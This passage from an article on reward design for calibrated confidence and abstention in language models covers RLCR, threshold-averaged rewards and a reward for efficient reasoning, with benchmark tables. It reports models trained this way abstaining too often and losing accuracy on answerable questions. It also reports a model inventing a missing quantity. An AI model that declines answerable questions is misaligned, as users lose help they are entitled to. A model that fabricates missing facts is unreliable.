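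Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of prompts. The first had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally come with two relevant paragraphs each. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so two-thirds of the prompts lacked evidence. The calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary RLVR, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). Across six other datasets, the error averaged 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with RLVR.

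The second set contained 15,000 ordinary mathematics problems, and the calibration error on mathematics still fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Better calibration therefore doesn't require prompts with missing evidence. But a model trained with RLCR always gives an answer, so it would tell the dog's owner "50 mg" and state a confidence instead of asking for the dog's weight.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) test more cleanly whether caution spreads beyond the training subject. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics problems. At first they stated a random threshold in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. The model's behavior changed little with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty.

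They then asked the model for its confidence instead and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds. When every threshold is equally likely, this average has the same formula as RLCR's reward. Training with this reward on mathematics problems also made the model's confidence more accurate on unfamiliar factual questions. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to the approach that failed, with a method for training models to follow a threshold stated in the prompt.

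### Rewarding efficient reasoning

The reward developed by Tsvilodub and colleagues encourages a reasoning model to stop once it notices that information is missing. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and the first mention of missing information is in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$0.5 + 0.5\,v - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $v$ is 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. Suppose a model notices in sentence 10 that the dog's weight is missing and eventually asks for it. It earns 0.63 if it reasons for 40 sentences and 0.92 if it stops after 12. If the reasoning never mentions missing information, the last term is zero.

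About 60% of the training prompts were unanswerable, including some with false premises. Two comparison rewards used the same prompts. One depended only on whether the final response was right, and the other also penalised length. The table gives AbstentionBench averages for three models with about 4 billion parameters.

| Reward | Abstained on subjective and false-premise questions | Abstained on other unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions from the first group | Correct on other answerable questions |
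|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Final response only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Final response and length | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| Efficient reasoning | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

All three rewards increased abstention, so the gain doesn't depend on rewarding efficiency. The efficient-reasoning reward increased abstention least on this benchmark. Its advantage was that accuracy on answerable questions did not fall, while reasoning became 44% shorter on average across all the tests. All three versions included many unanswerable prompts and gave credit for abstaining on them, so this study supports changing the prompts and the scoring together.

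The high share of unanswerable prompts may explain some of the lost accuracy, as in the hallucination-tax experiment, because the reward based only on the final response penalises abstaining on an answerable question no more than giving a wrong answer.

### Which questions each remedy reaches

A penalty teaches a model to act on its doubts, but the model must have them first. Let $u$ be the probability it assigns to a question being unanswerable and $p$ its chance of being right if the question is sound. If any definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, answering pays when

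$$(1-u)\,p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

For an obscure official's birthplace, $p$ is low. Ordinary answerable questions give the model plenty of practice at recognising when $p$ is low, because it often gets them wrong and is penalised. Results from TruthRL and from Wu and colleagues suggest that such training works and carries over to new factual questions.

For the dog's dose, $p$ is close to 1, since the multiplication is easy once the weight is known. With a penalty of 3, the model should ask for the weight only if it assigns a probability above 25% to the question being unanswerable. Training only on answerable questions gives the model no examples in which an easy calculation is wrong because a number is missing. The model might even learn that questions that look incomplete always have an answer.

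The penalty could still help a model that already detects the gap. Without a penalty, the model has no reason to ask even when it is 90% sure the weight is missing, but with a penalty of 3, that is more than enough to make asking the better choice. Reasoning models like s1.1, which detected that the ladder's length was missing and then made one up, might therefore improve without new prompts. The penalty is less likely to help with a subtle false premise, because the model may not detect it. In Wagner's tests, models' confidence in their answers poorly predicted whether a question was answerable.

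Experiments have not yet shown how far the effects of training with a penalty on answerable questions carry over to these cases. Wu and colleagues' main tests used mathematics problems and SimpleQA, where every question has an answer, while the data for TruthRL and the efficient-reasoning study already contained unanswerable questions. A penalty can't be applied to subjective questions until someone decides which responses count as wrong.

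Adding unanswerable prompts without changing the scoring doesn't teach a model to abstain, because an ordinary answer key gives the same reward to a guess at the dog's dose and a request for her weight. A three-valued reward fixes this without a special check for each question, provided the checker marks every definite dose as wrong and recognises the request as an abstention.
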